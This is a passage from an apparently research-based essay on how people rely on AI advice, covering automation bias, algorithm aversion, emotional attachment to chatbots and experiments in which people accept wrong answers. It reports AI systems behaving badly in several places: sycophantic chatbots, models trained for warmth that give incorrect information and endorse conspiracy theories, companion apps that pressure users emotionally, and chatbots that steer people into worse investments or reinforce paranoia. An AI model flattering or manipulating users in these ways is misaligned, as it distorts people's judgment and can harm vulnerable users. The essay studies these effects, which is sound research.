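If the two main percentages are treated as results on the same 100 cases, the system is right on 83, and a physician who always replaces its diagnosis with their own is right on 36. Even if the physician gets all 17 of the system's errors right, they can be right on only 19 of the other 83 cases. They would correct 17 wrong diagnoses and replace 64 correct ones with wrong ones. If they got fewer of the 17 right, the ratio would be worse. A doctor who follows this system has therefore made a better bet than one who routinely overrules it, even in a case where the system turns out to be wrong.

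Park relays TechCrunch's point that the test favored the system in one respect, because specialists or teams usually handle cases this difficult. The gap was smaller but still large on cases from an American emergency department, where the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not show what would happen to patients.

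The physicians also worked without the system, so the comparison shows how much accuracy doctors could lose by rejecting its advice, but not how often they would reject it. A real doctor would not overrule it every time. One who read its reasoning and overruled it only after finding a definite mistake could do better than either the doctor or the system alone. By the formula, at 83% accuracy, that doctor would need to be about five times as likely to overturn a wrong diagnosis as a right one.

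### What laboratory tasks leave out

Defenders of reliance also question whether experiments measure how people behave when they care about the outcome. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) reviewed studies of systems that explain their recommendations. They counted nine that found automation bias and four that did not, and looked at who took part in each.

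Five of the studies that found automation bias recruited workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people small sums for short tasks. These workers had no stake in their task, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend, and no special knowledge of it. Two more studies recruited people with relevant training but gave them unfamiliar work, such as labelling medical articles by topic. Three studies had experts do a task from their own jobs and found much weaker evidence of bias. All four studies that found no bias also had experts doing work that matched their expertise.

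The count is approximate, because the three groups of studies with bias add up to ten and the list of nine includes one study twice. The pattern does not depend on a single study, though, and Ziadeh and Knoche offer a simple explanation for it. People who do piecework online want to finish many tasks quickly, and may do only enough to get their work accepted.

Suppose a task pays $2 for 20 judgments, whether or not they are right. A worker who accepts every AI suggestion finishes in ten minutes and earns $12 an hour, while one who checks them takes twenty minutes and earns $6 an hour. Accepting everything is reasonable for this worker, but it is poor evidence of how a pharmacist, who could harm a patient and lose a licence, would use AI. Shaw and Nave's results partly fit this account of incentives, since participants rejected about twice as many wrong answers when they had a reward and immediate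 feedback.

But the review can't separate the effect of motivation from the effect of the task. Most of the studies that found bias also had participants make predictions about the future, which are harder to check than judgments about the present. Studies of experts are also often small, so they can easily miss a real effect. The radiologists in the studies by Dratsch, Taib and their colleagues were professionals reading mammograms, and wrong suggestions still seemed to lead many of them into errors. They may have been less careful because they knew that no patient was waiting for the result, but a lack of knowledge or interest in the subject doesn't plausibly explain their errors.

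Another objection is that people can accept an alarming share of an aid's errors while the total harm is small, if the errors are rare. Researchers need plenty of errors to measure how people respond to them, so they plant far more than a useful product would make. In the study by Taib and colleagues, 14 of the 60 cases were cancers that the software had missed. Suppose real screening had one such cancer for every 2,000 women. If the readers' detection rate for these cancers fell from 71% to 39%, as it did in the study, the software would cause one additional missed cancer for every 6,250 women, and a hospital would weigh that against the cancers it helped to find.

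Rare errors may still be harder to catch. According to the attention account in Parasuraman and Manzey's review, people check an aid less as it proves reliable, so the many planted errors in a laboratory study could make participants more alert than they would be at work. The artificially high error rate exaggerates the total harm but may understate how often people accept an error when one occurs.

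Participants also bring experience from outside the study. Someone whose chatbot has answered hundreds of questions well has reason to expect another good answer. Shaw and Nave's participants had only seven puzzles, which gave them few chances to learn that the researchers had rigged the study's chatbot to be wrong about half the time.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

For a while, research on advice seemed to show the opposite of automation bias. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey called people's reluctance to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes "algorithm aversion". In their experiments, watching a statistical model forecast made people less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* describes a common explanation, the "perfect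 automation schema", in which people expect a machine to be flawless and so take one error as a sign that it is broken, but attribute a person's error to circumstances.

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the reverse of algorithm aversion. Across a range of estimates and forecasts, people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The exception was professionals who made forecasts regularly. They relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made them less accurate. Businesses nonetheless took the idea of algorithm aversion seriously. The paper gives the example of Stitch Fix, a clothing company that combined algorithms with human judgment to choose customers' clothes but put a personal note from a stylist in every box.

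The two sets of findings are compatible, because Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were averse to an algorithm after seeing it err, while Logg and colleagues mostly studied people who had not seen one err. Later work suggests that the adviser people say they want can also differ from the one whose advice they use.

People tend to prefer human advice when asked in the abstract. In *Me vs. the machine?*, 283 participants rated their preference on ten topics from 0 for AI advice to 100 for human advice, and the average was 62.87. They preferred AI only for technology and software, at 46.08, and their preference for a human was strongest for dating and relationships. But people can behave differently when they have an actual answer to judge. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) asked participants to evaluate answers to economic questions and varied what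 they were told about whether each answer came from a person or an algorithm. Participants did not systematically favour the human answers.

*AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) found both patterns in the same series of experiments, with 1,176 participants. People followed investment recommendations from ChatGPT more often than those from a financial professional and were more satisfied with them. Yet when they could choose their adviser, most picked the professional. People's preference for the AI's advice was weaker when they saw how the investments were doing along the way, which is similar to Dietvorst's result. A good recommendation can lose money over a short period, so seeing the outcome may make people worse judges of the advice.

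Researchers at City St George's, University of London, have tested whether a preference for human advice affects how much people use it. By November 2026, more than 1,250 people had taken part in their investment experiments. Participants preferred human advice but adjusted their choices about as far towards advice from an AI. *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso and Kappes, 2023) describes two earlier experiments from this work, one with 138 participants and 32 rounds, the other with 578 participants and 26 rounds. In each round of a game with real incentives, participants chose how much to invest, saw advice from an AI or a human, and then made a final choice.

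On a scale like the one in *Me vs. the machine?*, participants in the first experiment averaged 56.78, a slight preference for humans. Their average weight of advice was 0.43, with no difference between the two kinds of adviser. At that weight, someone who first invested 40 and was advised to invest 60 would end at about 49. The second experiment replicated the results. People with a strong preference, however, took more of their favoured adviser's advice. Participants' stated intention to take the advice predicted their behaviour better than their preference between advisers did.

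The average weight of 0.43 means that participants relied slightly more on their own first estimates than on the advice, which is roughly what someone should do when the advice is about as good as their own judgment. If the advice was much better, they used too little of it. The average could also combine rounds in which people adopted the advice completely with others in which they ignored it.

People can rate AI advice above human advice without being more influenced by it. In an experiment reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants decided on a real donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or receiving no advice. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also as more sycophantic. The chatbots offered more facts and justified their recommendations more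 often. Yet donations were much the same in all three groups. Surveys of whether people trust AI are therefore weak evidence of how much it influences them.

### What users would have to know

The defence of reliance depends on what users know about the aid's errors. If the aid in the earlier example, which is right on 90 questions out of 100, makes all 10 of its errors among 20 questions on recent changes in the law, it is right on only half of those 20. A user who knows this can accept the other 80 answers and check only the 20. With the same skill as before, they correct 4 errors, overturn 1 right answer and score 93. That is 3 more than they would score by accepting every answer, and it takes a fifth of the effort of checking them all. A user who is wrong about the aid's weak points, and checks 20 answers that are all right, overturns 2 of them and scores 88.

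Accepting all of an aid's answers is therefore sensible only for someone who can't tell where the aid is weak and has good reason to think it is better than they are overall. Shaw and Nave's third experiment tests the second condition. Without reward or feedback, participants answered 42.4% of questions correctly on their own, while frequent users of the chatbot averaged about 52% across its right and wrong answers, so using it seems to have helped. With reward and feedback, people scored 64.2% on their own and frequent users scored about 63%. The comparison is rough because frequent users chose to consult the chatbot, but it seems to have had little to add once people were trying harder.

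The students' reliance on the aid in the cockpit experiment is harder to defend. The gauges were always right, so a student who read them correctly ran no risk of overturning a good recommendation. The only drawback of checking was that it took attention away from the joystick, and the students with the aid checked less but did not steer significantly better.

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, found that people followed a chatbot's investment advice whether it was good or bad. Participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better than the other. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by over 20 percentage points, while one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. At those rates, a chatbot would help people on balance only if it recommended the better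 fund somewhat more than half the time. Some participants knew that the chatbot came from a bank that could profit from their choice, which should have made them more selective, but it influenced them no less. Human advisers with a financial incentive also swayed people, but less than the chatbot did.

A financial incentive to be accurate is not enough to solve the problem. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that wrong advice can discourage people from admitting ignorance even when they have such an incentive.

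People can also know that AI makes mistakes without knowing which answers to doubt. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority surveyed people aged 18 to 40 who invest or are considering it. According to International Adviser's *Young investors placing too much trust in AI, FCA says*, 73% acknowledged that AI can give inaccurate information and 86% understood the need to check its sources, yet 38% were happy to make an investment decision on its output alone. The survey also found that 44% wrongly believed that financial information from AI is regulated, and 32% thought they would get compensation if acting on it went badly. Someone who expects compensation has less reason to check, so even if they weighed the effort against the risk sensibly, they would check too little.

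## The case that emotional reliance changes what people believe

On the third view, comforting people makes an assistant more believable to them. Someone who has talked to a chatbot every night through a divorce may take its word on pension rights partly because it has comforted them. Attention, the effort of checking and the system's accuracy can't explain that part of their trust, because they would have the same effect if nobody liked the assistant. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes this as a risk, saying that emotional dependence may impair people's ability to make free and informed decisions and leave them open to manipulation. Humanlike cues and long use may increase that risk.

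The argument is that regular contact makes people attached to an assistant, that attached people turn to it for advice and act on that advice, and that people who rely on its advice accept answers they would otherwise have questioned. None of the studies described here follows the same people through every step, so the argument depends on combining results from different groups.

In a chain like this, the effect shrinks quickly with each step. Suppose that raising contact by one standard deviation, a measure of how much people differ, raises attachment by 0.3 standard deviations, and that each of the two later steps has an effect of the same size. The effect of contact on acceptance of wrong answers is then 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.027 standard deviations, which most experiments are too small to detect. But a friendly, comforting answer might also persuade someone who has no attachment to the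 assistant, and some experiments test only this direct effect.

### From contact to attachment

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* reports a four-week trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. Its 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT, or about 11 per person per day. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the AI and problematic use.

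The assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of these outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes whichever group they were in, and those who trusted it more or felt more drawn to it were more dependent. The researchers did not assign the amount of use, so these results don't establish that heavy use causes dependence. Lonely people may talk to chatbots more. Everyone in the trial used the chatbot, so the null result also can't show how they would have fared without one.

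*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the same trial, did find a difference between the groups. Before and after a month of five-minute daily conversations, participants said whether they would rather discuss a personal matter with a person or an AI. The paper reports how their answers changed.

| Assigned conversations | Preference for a human | Preference for an AI |
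|---|---|---|
| Personal | Down 10.3% | Up 11.6% |
| Open-ended | Down 5.4% | Up 9.5% |
| Non-personal | Negligible change | Negligible change |

Shi and colleagues conclude that people can drift into emotional reliance through ordinary use. A worker might ask a chatbot for help with a tense email, complain about a colleague, get a sympathetic reply and then bring the next problem to the chatbot too. Shi and colleagues call this path dependence, meaning that earlier choices shape later ones. About a quarter of users in a representative American survey said they had turned to AI for emotional support, so this use extends well beyond companion apps.

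The result is suggestive, but people can state a preference without feeling attached, and they may not act on it. The essay also does not report a test of whether the changes differed significantly between the groups. Someone who finds a chatbot better at personal conversation than expected has good reason to become more willing to use it again, and that alone could produce the pattern.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) measured attachment more directly. They trained a "steering vector", a set of numbers they could add to a language model's internal calculations to make it seek a relationship with the user, or subtract to make it cold and formal. Five versions of the model ranged from −1, the coldest, to +1, the warmest. At the warm end, the model joked, expressed emotions and claimed to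 have lived experiences.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Each week they rated how sad they felt when the conversations ended, which the researchers call separation distress. Ratings were 6.04 points higher on a 100-point scale with the relationship-seeking versions than with the relationship-avoiding ones. They rose over the month in every group, mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access.

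The warm versions became less appealing as attachment grew. Their lead over the cold ones on how engaging people found them fell from 11 points at the start to 4 by the twentieth conversation. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the gap between liking and wanting in addiction research, where people keep seeking something that gives them less and less pleasure. They classed 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less.

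That percentage is less striking than it looks, because chance alone would put 25% of people in this group if each person's liking and wanting were equally likely to rise or fall and the two were unrelated. The comparison between versions is better evidence. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. Among people who also discussed emotional topics, it was one more for every 11.

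Attachment peaked at a warmth setting of +0.5 and was lower at the warmest setting, which may have seemed excessive or false. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and estimated that the median 2025 model corresponded to a setting of about +0.28, so ordinary assistants were already fairly close to the peak.

At the end of the study, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. They had reported much more separation distress than those who didn't, averaging 65.6 points against 35.9. But people were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to the relationship-seeking versions as a group than to the relationship-avoiding ones, partly because they also said goodbye often to the coldest version. Some of these goodbyes may have been ordinary politeness.

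Part of users' attachment to a chatbot also seems to come from how they already relate to chatbots, whatever the chatbot's design. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 303 people who already had AI companions, then asked 110 of them to talk to a new, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. People's views of their own companions strongly predicted their views of the generic chatbot, and the two sets of views began to converge from the third week. The study can't show how someone becomes attached for the first time, because everyone in it already had a companion.

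Companion apps can add pressure by sending messages that express needs. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users describe feeling responsible for a companion's emotional well-being. One participant's companion constantly asked her to reassure it that she loved it. Such requests could keep someone in a relationship they no longer enjoy, which would fit the pattern of wanting without liking.

### From attachment to taking advice

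Kirk and colleagues also measured reliance, but their measure combines wanting to discuss problems with the AI between conversations, acting on its advice and using information from it. The score could therefore rise because people want to talk to the AI more, with no change in whether they follow its advice. The table compares the effect of a relationship-seeking AI with that of discussing emotional topics instead of British policy debates. All figures are differences on 100-point scales.

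| Outcome | Relationship-seeking rather than relationship-avoiding AI | Emotional rather than political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling understood | +10.34 | +3.52 |
| Reliance | +2.71 | +8.61 |
| Comfort with sharing personal information | +2.47 | +6.66 |
| Rated helpfulness | +0.22 (not significant) | −4.34 |

The AI's manner had a large effect on how understood people felt but only a small one on how much they relied on it. The topic affected reliance three times as much, with people relying on the AI more in emotional conversations even though they found those less helpful. This could mean that they kept going back to the AI for comfort even when its advice was poor. A more ordinary explanation is that someone who discusses a family quarrel gets advice to act on and has a problem to return to, which is usually not true of someone who debates tax policy.

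People who used the warm versions felt more attached to the AI but did not rate it as more helpful, which is some evidence against the view that comfort makes advice seem better. If attachment affected how they judged its advice, it did so without raising their overall opinion of the AI.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, tested whether emotional support from an AI changes where people go for advice. Their five studies had 3,075 participants. In the longest, a three-week trial, they assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no AI. Participants with an AI had 12 conversations about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The AIs had the same instructions about tone and differed only in how they responded to the user's opinions,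 so the trial tested affirmation, not warmth in general.

People in every group were more inclined to take personal problems to close friends and family than to the AI. But this gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group (0.19 standard deviations). If answers follow a bell curve, a random member of the sycophantic group would have a smaller gap than a random member of the neutral group about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups were the same. People in the sycophantic group also reported stronger intentions to act on the AI's advice.

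The researchers estimated how much of the change in advice-seeking was explained by other changes they had measured. Feeling understood accounted for 59%, finding the conversations helpful for 48% and being in a better mood for 34%. These shares overlap, so they add up to more than 100%. Greater certainty did not explain the change. This analysis is the best evidence that comfort leads people to seek advice, but it is weaker than the comparison between groups, because the researchers could not randomly assign people to feel understood. Someone who liked the chatbot may have rated it highly on everything.

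Another of their studies let 500 people try all three styles without labels and choose one to continue with. The sycophantic AI was chosen by 54.6% of them. Those people were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

Choosing an AI for its understanding may also reduce the chance that someone else will correct it. In a study of 592 people, those who had just discussed a problem with the sycophantic AI were more likely to feel they had talked it through enough than those who had used the neutral one, by 0.26 standard deviations. They also expected that making a friend, partner or relative understand would take more effort. Over three weeks, however, the sycophantic AI's users did not spend less time with other people. They were slightly less satisfied with that time than the neutral group (5.51 out of 7,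 compared with 5.70).

In the three-week trial, the sycophantic AI also had no significant effect on how well people felt others understood them, how willing they were to admit they might be wrong, or how favourably they compared themselves with the average person. The effects it did have were no stronger among people with weak social networks or more prior trust in AI advice, which suggests that they are not confined to isolated or credulous users.

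In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied logs of 114 conversations that 110 adults had with the companion apps Replika and Character.AI, excluding those that were purely storytelling. They use "emotional overreliance" for reliance that becomes compulsive or exclusive or reduces the user's autonomy, for example when someone defers important decisions to the AI. This is different from accepting wrong answers, because a user could rely on an AI in this way even if its advice were always correct.

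At least one behaviour of this kind appeared in 63.2% of the conversations (72), but in only 9.8% of the users' messages. Evidence of harm to the user or their relationships appeared in 10.5% of conversations (12). As with the ChatGPT logs, counting whole conversations inflates the first figure, so it is a poor measure of how intense the reliance was. Some users lost confidence in their own judgment, which could make them more willing to accept a wrong answer, but the transcripts can't show whether the AI caused the loss. People who already doubt themselves may be more likely to ask an AI what to do.

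### From comfort to accepting wrong answers

Emotional contact does change people's beliefs about what the assistant is. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, users of the relationship-seeking versions moved 14.48 points towards seeing their AI as a friend, although on average they still saw it as more of a tool. They also agreed 11.01 points more that AI seems conscious and 4.93 points more that it really is conscious. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had just one conversation. A month later, there was no significant effect on their belief that AI really is conscious, so repeated contact may be necessary.

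A person can believe that an assistant has feelings and still doubt its factual claims. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether attributing mental capacities to language models leads people to trust them. The 470 participants watched either no video or a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. They then rated how far language models have 40 mental capacities, such as holding beliefs or feeling tired. People who saw the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76 out of 7, compared with 2.40 for everyone else, but they trusted the models' output less than people who saw the tool video (4.31 out of 7, compared with 4.77).

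Nine months later, Chen and colleagues showed the videos to 604 new participants and added a test of reliance. For each of eight difficult factual questions, participants read a response from a fictitious AI called Theta, then chose between two possible answers. Half of Theta's responses were wrong. The companion video again raised ratings of the AI's mental capacities, but it barely changed how often participants gave Theta's answer.

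| Video | Agreement with Theta's answers |
|---|---|
| None | 75.8% |
| Machines | 75.1% |
| Tools | 74.4% |
| Companions | 76.6% |

The differences between the groups were not significant (p = .487). The only sign that the videos affected reliance was that people who had seen the machine video agreed with 57% of self-contradictory responses, compared with 62% across all participants.

This is good evidence that describing an AI as a companion does not by itself make people believe its answers. It is weaker evidence about attachment, because watching a video is very different from confiding in an AI for a month. Theta's answers also had nothing to do with the participants' lives, and someone might ignore a companion's views on scuba diving but accept its account of why their sister is angry.

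*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) came closer to testing whether friendliness affects acceptance. The 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity. A chatbot gave them an answer to each question, and three of the six answers were wrong. Participants could ask the chatbot more, click a web search button or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited. They earned a small bonus for accuracy.

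The study compared a neutral chatbot based on GPT-4.1 with a warm one that answered in a friendlier style, with emojis, an opening "Amazing question!" and an offer to explore the topic together. The researchers made the warm answers by rewriting the neutral ones, so the facts were the same in both.

When the chatbot was wrong, participants' odds of agreeing with it were about twice as high with the warm version as with the neutral one (p = .030). For example, someone with a 40% chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have about a 58% chance with the warm one. In the same analysis, a substantial difference in trust in chatbots, one standard deviation, was associated with about the same increase in the odds.

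Yazan and colleagues estimated that warmth increased agreement almost as much when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. When it was right, warmth made the odds of agreement about 1.9 times as high (p = .057). They emphasise that the effect was significant only when the chatbot was wrong, but the fact that the two results fall on either side of the 5% threshold is not evidence that they differ. The simplest reading is that warmth makes people more willing to accept any answer, which reduces under-reliance as well as increasing overreliance.

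Warmth had no significant effect on accuracy, even on the questions where the chatbot was wrong. Agreement can increase without reducing accuracy because each question had three wrong options, so someone who would have chosen one wrong answer might switch to the chatbot's wrong answer. That switch would matter more if the chatbot's mistake were more dangerous than the one it replaced.

People with the warm chatbot were also no less likely to consult other sources. Habits varied far more from person to person than between the two chatbots. 82 participants visited ordinary websites on all six questions, and 63 never visited one. If the effect is real, warmth seems to influence which source people believe after they have looked, rather than whether they look.

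The result needs to be replicated. Yazan and colleagues tested warmth in at least eight statistical models, and if warmth had no effect, eight independent tests would still produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about a third of the time. The finding is stronger than that calculation implies, because the tests overlap and the researchers had predicted the effect on agreement, but it is still a single result from six questions. Participants also encountered the friendly style for only a few minutes, so the result supports the direct route from comfort to belief, but the study did not test the effect of long attachment.

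### Less critical users or a less accurate model

A friendly assistant could leave people with more false beliefs for two reasons. Its manner may make them less critical, or the training that made it friendly may have made its answers less accurate. The number of wrong answers people accept is the number the assistant gives multiplied by the share they accept, so either change increases it.

| | Assistant gives 10 wrong answers | Assistant gives 15 wrong answers |
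|---|---|---|
| Users accept 60% of wrong answers | 6 accepted | 9 accepted |
| Users accept 70% of wrong answers | 7 accepted | 10.5 accepted |

Suppose a company replaces a neutral assistant with a warmer one, and the number of wrong answers that users accept rises from 6 to 10.5. If users had stayed as critical as before, the number would still have risen to 9, so most of the increase comes from the model rather than from users becoming too attached.

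The experiment by Yazan and colleagues isolates the effect on users because both chatbots gave the same initial answers. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Nature*, 2026) isolates the effect of training on the model's answers. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) summarises an earlier version of that work, in which models with extra training in empathy became more likely to give incorrect information, promote conspiracy theories and endorse users' mistaken beliefs. Even a careful reader with no feelings about the assistant would therefore face more errors.

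In the longer trials, it is harder to tell whether a change in people's beliefs or plans came from the comfort, from what the AI told them, or from both. Kirk and colleagues checked that their relationship-seeking versions still wrote coherently, but a coherent answer can be false. In the three-week sycophancy trial, the content of the advice differed by design, because one version affirmed what users thought and another did not.

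The distinction affects what a developer should do. If a friendly tone makes people less critical, a developer could use a less friendly tone when the answer is uncertain. If training makes the model less accurate, changing the style of the finished answer will not correct its errors, and the developer has to change the training or retest the model's accuracy afterwards.

### Feedback between chatbots and vulnerable users

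The most serious version of the argument concerns people who develop or deepen delusions while talking to a chatbot. Dohnány and colleagues, several of whom are psychiatrists or neuroscientists, explain this as "bidirectional belief amplification". Their article's title refers to *folie à deux*, a condition in which two people share and strengthen the same delusion.

Suppose a man suspects that his colleagues are plotting against him. He tells a chatbot that two of them stopped talking when he came into a meeting, and it replies that his suspicion is understandable. He takes this as outside confirmation, becomes more certain and describes the next incident in stronger terms. The chatbot then adapts its replies to those terms because they are part of the conversation. He also feels that the chatbot understands him better than his friends do, so he talks less to the people most likely to disagree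 with him.

Dohnány and colleagues expect the risk to be higher for people with certain mental health conditions. People with psychosis, for instance, tend to reach confident conclusions from little evidence. Isolation can lead to longer conversations with chatbots, and social anxiety can make a companion that never rejects anyone especially appealing. Separate experiments test whether an agreeable assistant also makes ordinary opinions more extreme.

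To test the feedback, they simulated 300 conversations between two copies of the language model GPT-4o-mini. One played a user with some degree of paranoia, and the other played a chatbot with one of six personalities, which ranged from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. After ten turns about a worrying event at work, each one's paranoia had increased the other's.

The simulation shows that a chatbot can adapt to a user's paranoia in an unhelpful way. A language model also played the user, so a real person might react differently. Some of the chatbots had instructions to reinforce paranoia, so the results do not show how often an ordinary product would do so.

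Most of the evidence about real people comes from case reports. News stories describe delusions, suicides and violence after intense chatbot use, and two of the article's contributors have seen similar patterns in patients with emerging psychosis or mania at British clinics. Nguyen and colleagues cite a lawsuit in which a mother alleges that her 14-year-old son became deeply attached to a Character.AI persona and withdrew from offline activities before his death by suicide.

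Such reports can identify a danger nobody had thought to look for, and a full transcript can show what a chatbot told someone and when, but neither can show what would have happened without the chatbot. A person who is becoming psychotic may talk to it more because of the illness, and a delusion that would once have been about a radio or a neighbour may now be about an AI.

The reported cases also can't show how common the harm is. ChatGPT has 700 million weekly users, according to Dohnány and colleagues. If 20 in every 100,000 of them developed psychosis each year for unrelated reasons, that would be 140,000 people, many of whom would have discussed their fears with the chatbot beforehand. Hundreds of alarming cases could therefore appear even if chatbots caused none of them. Chatbots could also cause many cases that never reach a newspaper or a clinic. To tell these possibilities apart,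 researchers would need to compare the rate of new illness among similar people who use chatbots to different degrees, and establish whether the heavy use or the symptoms came first.

Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They describe many parts of their proposal as speculative and say that it is unknown how common the feedback is. They also cite a study in which seeing a chatbot as intelligent predicted changes in people's answers to general knowledge questions better than seeing it as conscious did. That result fits the video experiments by Chen and colleagues and suggests that perceived competence may matter more than companionship for ordinary factual beliefs.

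### Humanlike assistants and the benefits of comfort

Some experiments have found that a more humanlike assistant has less influence. The Georgia Tech press release *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) describes four experiments by the psychologist Sidney Scott-Sharoni. In one, people answered trivia questions, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. The more humanlike they found the AI, the less often they changed their answers to match it. In another, people made moral decisions, such as what to do when a restaurant undercharges. They liked a humanlike voice agent better but followed a robotic one more.

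The other two experiments tested belief less directly. In a cooperation game, people became less cooperative over time with a humanlike agent but not with a robotic one. In a driving simulation, people did not consistently obey either kind of agent. Scott-Sharoni attributes the overall pattern to automation bias, since people may see a machine as more objective than a person and trust it somewhat less when it seems human.

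The press release gives no figures, so readers can't judge the size of these effects. The trivia result is also a correlation between people's ratings and their behaviour, and those who resisted the AI's answers might have differed in other ways. Still, the findings challenge any simple claim that liking an AI leads people to believe it. They don't necessarily contradict Yazan and colleagues, because an assistant's warmth and humanlikeness can vary independently. Warmth might make people more willing to agree with an assistant while humanlikeness makes it seem less objective, so a product with both could have little net effect.

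Emotional reliance can also help people. Dohnány and colleagues cite research in which users reported greater happiness, non-judgmental insight and fewer suicidal thoughts. Shi and colleagues point out that an AI is available late at night or straight after an argument, and that people can confide in it without embarrassment or fear of burdening a friend. Feeling comfortable with an assistant could also improve the advice people get. For example, someone who feels able to mention a drinking problem gives the assistant information it needs to answer a question about their medication safely.

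Reports of benefit, like reports of harm, come from people with a story to tell and don't show how those people would have felt otherwise. The trial by Kirk and colleagues compared people who talked to a relationship-seeking AI with people who talked to a relationship-avoiding one. The first group felt slightly better immediately after talking to the AI, by 2.53 points out of 100, but this advantage shrank over the month. After four weeks, the two groups did not differ significantly in emotional health or in loneliness and social connection. People who had discussed emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

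## Whether people notice when the AI is wrong

If most reliance on AI is reasonable, people should follow it less when its advice is bad, when a mistake would have more serious consequences for them, and after they have seen it fail. If people defer too readily, their reliance will fall too little in these cases. Both predictions apply whether or not people feel attached to the assistant, and most experiments testing them involved an AI that participants had never used before.

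To follow bad advice less often, a person needs some sign that it is bad. The sign can come from their own knowledge, a flaw in the AI's reasoning, or later feedback that the answer was wrong. Participants' access to these signs varied widely between experiments, which explains much of the variation in the results.

### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Most studies of overreliance count right and wrong answers. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Chiara Marcoccia, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro also counted how often people declined to answer. Across five experiments, 3,132 participants got the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. All of them could write "I don't know" or leave the box blank, and some could also consult an AI.

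The researchers picked details that people rarely write about online, because language models have little text to learn them from and tend to invent an answer. The model in the experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, got them wrong almost every time. Three stronger models, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, often answered correctly, but all three failed on the hardest question, about the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy.

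In Study 1a, participants could put each question to the live model, which failed to respond to about one request in ten. Study 1b therefore repeated the experiment with stored answers, which the later studies also used. In Studies 2 to 4, half of the participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer.

| Study | Participants | Paid for accuracy | Declined, without AI → with AI | Correct, without AI → with AI |
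|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | No | 36% → 6% | Not reported |
| 1b | 310 | No | 44% → 3% | Not reported |
| 2 | 812 | No | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| 2 | | Yes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| 3 | 843 | No | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| 3 | | Yes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| 4 | 853 | No | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
| 4 | | Yes | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

The rate of declining fell most in Study 1b, from 44% to 3%. The paper's headline fall in accuracy, from 27.5% to 9.2%, is for the unpaid participants in Studies 2 to 4 combined. In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as summaries now do above many search results, and people declined just as rarely as when they had to ask for it.

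Among the unpaid participants in Study 4, those without AI declined to answer 35 of every 100 questions, got 27 right and got 38 wrong. Those with AI declined 1, got 7 right and got 92 wrong. On balance, about 34 of the 54 additional wrong answers replaced an "I don't know", and the other 20 replaced right answers that people would have given without AI.

The unpaid participants with AI seem to have copied it nearly every time. By the researchers' answer key, one of the AI's 18 stored answers was acceptable (a green turtle), and another was half right (a white uniform, but with blue trim instead of red). Someone who copied every answer would therefore score between about 6% and 11%, and these participants scored between 7% and 11%.

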